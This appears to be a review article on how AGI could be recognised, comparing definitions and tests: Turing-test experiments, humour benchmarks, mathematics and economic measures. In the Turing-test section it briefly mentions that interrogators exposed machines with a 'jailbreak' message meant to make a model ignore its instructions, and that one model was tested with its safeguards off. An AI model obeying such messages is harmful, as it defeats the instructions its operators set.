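# How AGI would be recognised: tests of humour, self-awareness and creativity compared with tests of mathematics and paid work

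## What people mean by AGI and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI systems, which do one kind of thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces, however well they do it. Researchers have wanted machines with human-like intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, but they have never agreed on what would count as success. Some would test the hardest uses of language, such as passing as a person, making people laugh, knowing oneself or writing something original. Others would test mathematics, and others paid work. The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or be close.

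Much confusion about AGI comes from treating breadth of ability and level of skill as the same thing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman skill without breadth. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text) had breadth but little skill, as they could attempt almost anything but were barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine far cleverer than any human, or a conscious one, but the meaning used here includes neither.

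### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, on how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do the work of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. The examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems would not have to be "conscious" or have any other ability that their work did not require.

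The phrase caught on through Goertzel, who recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but used it for the book and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

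Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the rival term "strong AI" because it made every existing system "weak AI", and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them. "AGI" also had the attraction of recalling the *g* factor, psychologists' name for a pattern in human test scores: people who do well on one sort of mental task tend to do well on others, as if some general ability lay behind them all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes with some surprise that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing, even though that literature defines it.

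### Four kinds of definition

The most abstract definition in common use rests on goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment can be a puzzle, a game or a factory. They then wrote the idea as a formula:

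$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that describes $\mu$. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward is bounded, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. No computer can calculate the exact value, because no procedure finds $K$ in every case, and Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition, not a practical test. The scale also doesn't show where human performance falls, so anyone who uses it to claim that AGI has arrived must first decide what score is high enough.

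*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is the breadth of a person's abilities and proficiency is their depth, and the system needs both.

Some definitions of intelligence depend less on what a system can do than on how it learned to do it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence on this view, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could have known about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. An AGI would then be a system that picks up new skills, across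 the range of things people do, as efficiently as a person does.

The last kind of definition is economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to what Gubrud had in mind in 1997. This is narrower than some older ideas. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts how people in the field once included physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car, then limited the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer as robotics fell behind, and later to only those computer tasks with economic value. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* in April 2026 but did not define AGI there.

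Every definition that uses people as the yardstick faces the objection that people are not general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a standard for this reason. Chollet agrees that people are not fully general. Humans navigate easily in two dimensions, with more trouble in three and not at all in four, and they cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. But he still favours the human range of tasks, because a measure of intelligence always needs a stated range and the human one is the only one we can currently assess. That seems the better answer for anyone who wants to run a test, though it means that "general" in AGI is shorthand for "as general as humans".

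### Three families of test

*Language-centred tests* judge whether a system can hold a conversation like a person's, tell a joke that gets a laugh, report accurately on itself, or write a good story. The argument for them is that language covers everything people think about. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to much broader abilities, because predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. Human brains, however, separate language from other kinds of reasoning, and some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. A practical difficulty is that most of these tests need human judges, who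 can disagree.

*Mathematical tests* do not need judges. A numerical answer is right or wrong, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Mathematics is therefore the clearest example of a verifiable task, meaning one whose answer a machine can check. Hard mathematics also requires long chains of abstract reasoning in which one mistake ruins the result. However, Legg and Hutter point out that feats of memory and calculation once seemed hallmarks of human intelligence and turned out to be trivial for computers. Although research mathematics is very different from mental arithmetic, this precedent is a reason to be careful about inferring general ability from it.

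*Economic tests* use work that people pay for. In some, a system does tasks from real occupations and experts grade the results. Others measure wages, jobs replaced or profit, which has figured in an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. These tests measure something that matters whatever one thinks about intelligence, and Chollet grants that performance on a task is a good measure when doing that task is all one wants from the system. But financial measures also depend on prices, laws, customers' habits and the quality of a sales team.

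The choice of definition largely determines which family of tests looks relevant. A system might keep a company's books better than any accountant but be unable to store anything new in long-term memory. Under OpenAI's definition, it has taken over one economically valuable occupation, and the natural next step is to try it on others. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including long-term memory storage, so a system with none of it could score at most 90% on a scale where 100% means AGI. Mathematics is another of the ten, but their list of topics stops at calculus, so a system would not score higher for proving new theorems. Their battery spans more than one family, since it tests reading, writing and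 mathematics alongside memory, hearing and sight.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under those based on a profile of human abilities or the efficiency of learning. Under economic definitions it stayed undecided, because there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing labour. The verdicts are weak evidence, since one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Whatever the verdicts, the definitions measure different quantities, so more data about one quantity will not settle an argument about another.

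### What passing a test would show

When people say that we will identify AGI by its jokes, theorems or earnings, they may mean any of three things. They may mean that any system that passes such a test is AGI, that any system that fails is not, or that passing is an early sign that makes AGI more likely without settling the matter.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed in 1950 that machines be judged by typed conversation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he regarded passing his test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. An intelligent machine might play the game badly, so failing would not prove that it couldn't think. Critics have mostly disputed that passing is sufficient. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could in principle give all the right replies without any real intelligence, for instance by looking them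 up in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter note that this objection, if valid, applies to almost every test of intelligence, because almost all of them look only at outward behaviour. Philosophers seem torn about it. *The Turing test as interactive proof* contrasts the conventional wisdom that the test is hopeless as a sufficient condition with the strong feeling that it would be plain stubbornness to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed.

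A system that fails a requirement for AGI is ruled out, but one that passes may still not be AGI. A requirement must also be something that the people in the comparison can do. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, then proving new theorems or filling a comedy club cannot be a requirement, because hardly any well-educated adults do either. People often forget this. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* jokes that machines now have to solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human".

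Treating a test as an early sign is the most modest of the three positions and probably the most common, but it requires a reason to think that the tested ability goes along with others. In people it usually does. As Chollet observes, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would have helped them learn many other things. A chess program can reach the same skill without necessarily having any general ability. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task itself is to learn new skills across a broad range. This is a strong argument against treating any single skill as sufficient, but a weaker one against treating it as an early sign, because researchers can find out whether abilities go together in a given kind of machine. In his claim about language, Agüera y Arcas is in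 effect arguing that they do in language models.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a benchmark could be a thousand photographs of cats and dogs, with one point for each correct label. Every system faces the same tasks, so the comparison is fair and easy to repeat. Science News likens benchmarks to student exams, and they have many of the same weaknesses.

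An exam is a *proxy*, something people measure in place of what they want to know. Chess was for decades a proxy for thinking. According to Scientific American, it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Either people changed the standard once a machine had met it, or they learned that chess had been a poor proxy.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in the data from which a model learned. It can produce a score that overstates the model's ability, just as a pupil who saw the exam paper the night before can get full marks while knowing very little. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it has happened. Science News reports that OpenAI raised suspicion by funding FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and having access to the test data while developing a model that it then tested on those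 problems.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If ten pupils all get 98 or 99 out of 100 in a spelling test, the teacher cannot tell which of them spells best, though a harder test might spread their scores widely. The best systems can answer a saturated benchmark's questions easily, but may still lack part of the ability it was meant to measure.

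The *harness* is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees between steps. A model may get a long calculation wrong without tools but right in a harness with a calculator and a file for notes. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and two published scores for the same model can differ simply because the harnesses were different.

The most important of these terms is *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the trait its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl formalised it, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that bear on it. Take a made-up test of humour in which a model picks the funnier of two captions for a cartoon. One would want to know whether picking captions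 covers the whole of being funny or only the part that is easy to score, and whether models with high scores make real audiences laugh. The scores should also agree with those from other tests of humour, and should not simply follow scores for something else, such as general knowledge.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies that last check to 56 benchmarks and cites earlier research in which the ranking of models on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. A model could climb such a ranking by becoming more capable overall, whether or not it had become safer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or on no definition, and for slightly under half the makers had published neither an argument nor data to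 show that the benchmark measured it. A test without published evidence of validity may still be valid, so the review doesn't fully support *The Benchmark Trap*'s conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless. But anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of general intelligence still has to show that the benchmark measures it.

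## The Turing test: conversation as the measure

The oldest language-centred test is Alan Turing's, proposed in 1950. For decades it was mostly a thought experiment, apart from occasional chatbot contests, because no machine came close to passing. Language models have now passed a controlled version, so the old argument about what a pass would show is no longer hypothetical.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by studying how people ordinarily use the words, since that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them questions and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, and both type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. A machine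 then takes the man's place. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when the man was playing.

Turing chose conversation because he thought questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The sample questions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* ask for a poem, a sum and a chess move. Typing the answers also excludes qualities he thought irrelevant, since he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition or a man for being slower than an aeroplane.

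A machine in Turing's game must be ready for chess, verse, arithmetic and whatever else the interrogator asks about, whereas a chess program only has to play chess. One short test can therefore cover a wide range of abilities without anyone listing them beforehand. Interrogators also make up their questions on the spot and can follow up on any weakness they notice, so contamination (test questions appearing in the training data) is less of a worry than with a fixed benchmark.

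In Turing's specimen sum, the witness adds 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, replies 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, it fits the game. To pass, a machine has to imitate human weaknesses as well as strengths, and one that answered every sum instantly and correctly would give itself away.

### The three-party experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a controlled trial of the game. The first results appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the version published in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026 added a longer replication. Most earlier trials with good language models had used a simpler format, in which a judge chats with one partner and says whether it is a person. That judge can compare the partner only with an idea of how people chat. In the three-party format,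 the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side, knowing that exactly one of them is human. This seems to be harder for the machine, since judges in earlier three-party trials had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to hold two conversations side by side on a split screen, then gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that fast replies would not give away which witness was the machine. The final data covered 1,023 games. The conversations were short, with a median of eight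 messages.

Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. In the plain set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The other set added a *persona prompt*, an instruction to behave as a particular kind of person, in this case someone young and introverted who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o with the plain instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on simple hand-written rules.

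The replication's 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had retired the older model by then. The table gives each system's *win rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| AI witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
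| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and current slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time. Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably better.

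### Why 50% is the reference point

An interrogator who could not tell the two witnesses apart would have to guess, and would pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore count a system as passing when its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Interrogators who click at random would also produce a 50% win rate, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine in about three-quarters of the five-minute games and 83% of the longer ones, so most of them were evidently paying attention. The rule is also lenient when there are few games. LLaMa's 45% among the students counts as a pass, but it comes from 108 games, and a true rate of 40% could easily have produced it.

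A score well above 50%, such as GPT-4.5's 73%, is stranger because it means that interrogators picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the real person. They could still tell the two apart, in the sense that reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, regard any such score as a sign that the experimenters did something wrong, because a machine should never seem more human than people do. Jones and Bergen have a better explanation. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can match their idea of a person more closely than most real people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they, like GPT-4.5, had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

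Other thresholds are possible. Turing compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, so his threshold would be the man's success rate, but Jones and Bergen did not run that game. Rahimov and colleagues mention a common later reading, that a machine passes if no more than about two-thirds of judges identify it. By that standard, GPT-4.5 without a persona would have passed with both groups combined, since interrogators identified it 64% of the time, but it would have failed with the students alone.

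### What the judges asked and what persuaded them

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions did, in only 12%.

The interrogators' most common reasons for their verdicts likewise concerned style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase (27%), and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some wrote that they could "just tell". Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, probably because the models had been trained on vast amounts of text about both. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Few did either, though, and those who did may have been more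 skilful anyway.

Interrogators were less likely to judge a witness human if it seemed to know too much. One of their most reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something any AI would know. Similarly, some chose ELIZA because it was so unlike a modern chatbot. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

### From "judged human" to "generally intelligent"

The details of the experiment make it hard to take the result as evidence of AGI, though some academics have done so, including in a *Nature* essay.

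The win rate is not a reliable measure of general intelligence. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, by giving the model a shy character and a slangy way of typing, but it added no knowledge, memory or reasoning ability. GPT-4o with plain instructions did no better than ELIZA, although nobody thinks the two are equally intelligent.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. A model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI, and developers could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't make the score better evidence of intelligence, because a persona raises the score without making the model more able, whether it is prompted or trained in. The lower score is arguably more revealing, since an intelligent system that knew it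 was in a Turing test would work out how to behave. Bergen comes close to this argument in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes. That would be a gap in social judgement, although the people they competed against only had to be themselves.

The small talk is a bigger problem for Turing's argument. He favoured conversation because questions can cover almost any field, but a test measures only what its questions do cover. An examiner who may ask about any part of medicine but spends the interview on the candidate's holidays has not tested the candidate's medical knowledge. Most of these games did not touch on mathematics, planning or learning anything new, and eight messages leave little room for them. In terms of construct validity, the test covered only a small part of the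 trait it was meant to measure.

According to Jones and Bergen, superficial features can make a model fail but can't by themselves make it pass, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. That is fair, and a win rate of 73% against real people takes skill at conversation. But the interrogators were mostly judging manner and personality, so that is where the skill lies. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that its results should be weighed alongside other evidence when judging intelligence. In 1950 a lack of intelligence was the main thing likely to expose a machine, so seeming human and being intelligent went together, which is no longer the case.

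### Imitation beyond conversation

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues looked for the same effect across a wider range of tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks (captioning an image, giving a word association and holding a conversation) and three visual ones (naming an image's main colour, naming the objects in it and moving one's gaze around it). In 72,191 trials, 1,916 human judges decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. Most judges saw a single answer or a finished conversation and could not ask questions, which is why the researchers call the tests "Turing-like".

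The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, sums up each task in one number:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(H \mid H) + p(M \mid M)\big)$$

Here $p(H \mid H)$ is the share of human answers that judges called human, and $p(M \mid M)$ is the share of machine answers that they called machine. Guessing would give a value of 0.5, and judges who were always right would get 1. The result was 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations, and it was about as low for the visual tasks. Some of these low scores reflect the judges' limits more than the machines' ability. People did no better than chance when the researchers showed them a record of eye movements laid over the wrong picture, so fooling them on that task shows little about a machine's ability. Simple statistical classifiers, trained on examples, beat the human judges on most of the tasks.

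The finding most relevant to AGI is that success at imitating people had little to do with scores on the usual measures. The captioning program GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for a person. If imitation were a good proxy for general ability, one would expect it to improve as those scores rose. The evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from captioning, where the standard measures are based on how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues say they are not trying to measure intelligence.

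### Harder versions of the test

Many people object that five minutes of chat with an untrained stranger is a weak version of Turing's idea. Rahimov and colleagues want longer conversations, expert judges, rewards for right answers, internet access, and tasks such as building a website. They attribute some of the errors in Jones and Bergen's study to its design, because participants switched between roles and got no bonus for being right.

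They also ran their own experiment. In the simple version, a judge talked to one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. It also added a quiz to screen out inattentive participants and a bonus for both the judge and the human witness if the judge was right. When the model had a human persona, judges were right 44% of the time in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced one. With plain instructions, the figures were 68% and 93%. But each condition had only 29 to 41 judges, and too much changed at once to tell which change mattered. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, about one four-hundredth the size of the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen used. The experiment shows that judges identify a weak model more often in a stricter test, but not whether they would do the same with a strong one.

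The evidence is mixed on whether longer conversations help judges identify the machine. Both language models still passed at fifteen minutes. However, in a like-for-like comparison of the Prolific groups, the rate at which LLaMa was judged human fell from 65% to 56% with the extra time, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped judges a little, although LLaMa's drop could be due to chance. No conversation in these experiments lasted an hour or more, which Jones and Bergen suggest trying next.

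Expertise seems to help judges more than practice does. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than other people did. A short course of practice with feedback made no significant difference to ordinary judges. Live questioning also helped. Judges who questioned both a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo told them apart every time, though the model sometimes announced that it was an AI. Judges made some mistakes against a newer model with its safeguards switched off.

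Using chatbots as judges would not make the test stricter. In October 2026, the Russian business magazine Инк reported on a study at Université Paris Cité in which seven chatbots acted as interrogators. They identified another AI in 3 of 98 tests, and never when it had the detailed persona of a 21-year-old runner who plays the jazz trumpet.

A harder test is not necessarily a better test of intelligence. Zhang and colleagues note that technical talk about chemistry or physics can expose a machine because it handles such topics too easily. An expert judge would notice this sooner, and the machine would fail because its knowledge exceeded a person's. Rahimov and colleagues suggest using an expert, such as a software engineer, as the human witness. This would partly solve the problem, since judges could set both sides demanding work and expect both to do it well. But once the test consists of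 writing software, a judge can grade the software, and whether its author seems human no longer matters. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from the University of Cambridge, reports that Umang Bhatt and his co-authors went further, arguing in *Science* that researchers should stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human.

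## Humour: jokes that make people laugh

Getting a laugh seems harder to fake than passing the Turing test, where a typo or a bit of slang was often enough to win over a judge. *Cartoon Humor Test for AGI* (Continuations blog, 2019) proposed asking a machine to explain why captions in the *New Yorker*'s cartoon contest are funny, and then to write a funny one itself. In *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2025) suggests that a truly funny new joke may be the missing "fire alarm" for AGI. He notes that language models could explain jokes early on but had still not written any as good as a good stand-up comedian's.

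### Why a joke might be good evidence

Kim and Chilton's *HumorSkills* uses a classic joke to explain how jokes work. A patient asks in a whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in. We first take the patient's whisper for a symptom, then realise that he has come for an affair.

To write that joke, someone has to know how doctors' visits and affairs usually go, and predict that readers will think of illness first. The same words also have to fit the second meaning, and readers have to find that meaning themselves. A programmer solving a coding puzzle doesn't need to predict what anyone will think.

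*LaughBench*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case most fully. Its author argues that to make people laugh, you must anticipate a false inference they will make and avoid making it yourself. The author thinks a model can do fairly well on existing mathematics and programming benchmarks with an excellent memory for old problems. Memorising jokes should help less, since people rarely laugh at a joke they already know.

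A laugh is evidence of ability only if somebody has checked that the joke is new, because an audience that hasn't heard a joke before may not know it was copied. Omni's *Stulna skämt sprids av sexiga AI-komiker*, a Swedish news item from November 2026, relays a *New York Times* report about AI-generated comedians that perform jokes stolen from human comedians. Viewers seem not to notice or not to care, and some of the copies reach more people than the originals. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which 90% of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT reused just 25 templates.

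There is also some evidence that humour and intelligence are linked in people. *LaughBench* points to the high IQs of professional comedians, and *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a correlation between the two. As with chess, though, the link need not hold for machines.

### The LaughBench result

*LaughBench* is an informal test. Over several months, its author looked for models whose new jokes got a laugh more often than text does by accident, and found none. The strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, got an occasional smile, which the author saw as a "spark of intelligence" that earlier models had not shown to the same degree.

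The author chose laughter because it is "fairly objective". People can talk themselves into admiring a bad poem, but it is usually clear whether they laughed. Another reader might have laughed at different jokes, though, and the only judge knew that the jokes came from AI. The post reports no comparison with new jokes by people. Many readers get through a page of professional jokes without laughing aloud, so a score of zero may be weaker evidence against the AI than it seems.

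One commenter found models funnier when they slip a witty line into ordinary writing than when someone asks them for a joke, because the request makes them try too hard. One such line had made the commenter laugh out loud. Another commenter replied that people are the same. If so, many witty people would also do badly on *LaughBench*, which measures joking on demand.

A third commenter wondered whether models would master the test once AI companies trained them for it. A commenter on an earlier LessWrong post, *The last laugh: exploring the role of humor as a benchmark*, blamed chatbot training for making models humourless, and believed that a GPT-4-level model trained on human feedback about humour could reach the top 1% of professional comedians. Nobody in either discussion tested this. If it is right, flat jokes are evidence of how companies train their models, not of how intelligent the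 models are, and a company could make a model funny without making it more capable in general.

### Explaining jokes

Understanding a joke is a different skill from writing one. Researchers often test understanding with the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption every week and readers suggest captions. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned more than a decade of contests into three tasks. A model had to pick the caption that belonged to a cartoon, tell a finalist from a weaker entry, and explain why a caption was funny.

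*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) introduced HumorBench, a benchmark that makes explanations of cartoon jokes easier to score. For each cartoon, the researchers listed the facts and mental leaps a reader needs to get the joke, and an automatic grader checked whether the model's explanation contained them. In July 2025, no model got above 60% on the harder cartoons, which take several steps of reasoning or obscure cultural knowledge. Models that scored high also tended to do well on science and mathematics benchmarks. If that correlation still holds, today's models should explain jokes much better, because they have improved so much at mathematics.

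The correlation suggests that getting jokes goes along with other kinds of reasoning in language models, which supports part of the case for humour. But if a mathematics score largely predicts how well a model explains jokes, testing its explanations adds little to testing its mathematics.

### Choosing the funnier joke

A bet about AI between the critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage includes the task of knowing when to laugh, which takes taste as well as understanding. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo could pick the funnier of two *New Yorker* captions about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To make the task harder, the benchmark hides one of a contest's ten best captions among captions ranked around 1,000th. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) found that the best general-purpose models still lagged behind human experts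 at ranking captions, but that a small amount of training on people's preferences brought them up to expert level. This suggests that developers can train at least this skill directly.

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on *Cards Against Humanity*, a rude party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. It used 4,947 rounds from an online version, in which a person had chosen one of ten cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose from the same ten cards twice, with the cards in a different order each time. They picked the person's card between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

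That score is low, but so are the comparison figures. Always choosing the most popular card would have matched the person's choice 19% of the time, and a statistical model trained on players' choices matched it just under 20% of the time. Fettach and colleagues could not measure from their data how often two people agree, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

The models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, much more often than they agreed with people. This was partly because they favoured the same topics. Four of the five chose cards about bodies and bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. The position of the cards also affected the models' choices, even though the order was random. DeepSeek's model favoured the third card and Grok the last.

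### Writing jokes

Sakabe and colleagues studied *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players respond to a topic with a funny line. They chose 200 topics from two oogiri websites and gathered eight answers to each. Three were written by people and had received the most votes, an average number and the fewest. Three were written by AI models. The last two were meant to fail, one because it was serious and the other because it was the winning answer to a different topic. Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities, and the models then rated the same answers. The table gives the average funniness ratings from people and from GPT-4.1.

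| Answer | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.1, serious on purpose | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Winning answer to another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 |

People ranked the best model's answers just below the average human answer. The models date from 2025, and the human competitors post on comedy websites for fun, so an ordinary adult might well have done worse than the models. GPT-4.1 was a poor judge. It hardly separated the best human answers from the worst, ranked the AI answers highest, and gave respectable scores to irrelevant answers.

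Sakabe and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria that people and models use. People's ratings for funniness most closely followed their ratings for "empathy", meaning how easily they could relate to an answer, while the models' ratings most closely followed novelty. For one topic, the task was to write a line to say while tearing up a coupon. The top human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1's answer was "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?" People rated the first 2.00 for funniness and the second 0.75. Both lines are unexpected, but only the first suggests a situation that explains why someone would tear up the coupon. The correlation doesn't prove that being relatable makes an answer funny, though, because people may relate more easily to jokes they enjoy.

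A better procedure can partly make up for a model's weakness. Kim and Chilton built a system that writes captions for Instagram photos. GPT-4o first describes the photo in detail and lists everyday conflicts that the photo resembles. A version of the older GPT-3.5, further trained on just 80 popular captions, then writes 30 candidates, and another model picks the best five. One caption for a photo of a demolition site was "Me mopping up my last relationship". Young fans of this kind of humour, who did not know that AI was involved, rated captions from 1 to 5. They rated the system's captions 0.21 points higher than GPT-4o's own and almost as high as the most popular human ones.

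GPT-3.5 was already an old and fairly weak model, but with some help it wrote captions nearly as good as the best human ones in one narrow genre. This weakens the idea that a funny joke demonstrates general intelligence.

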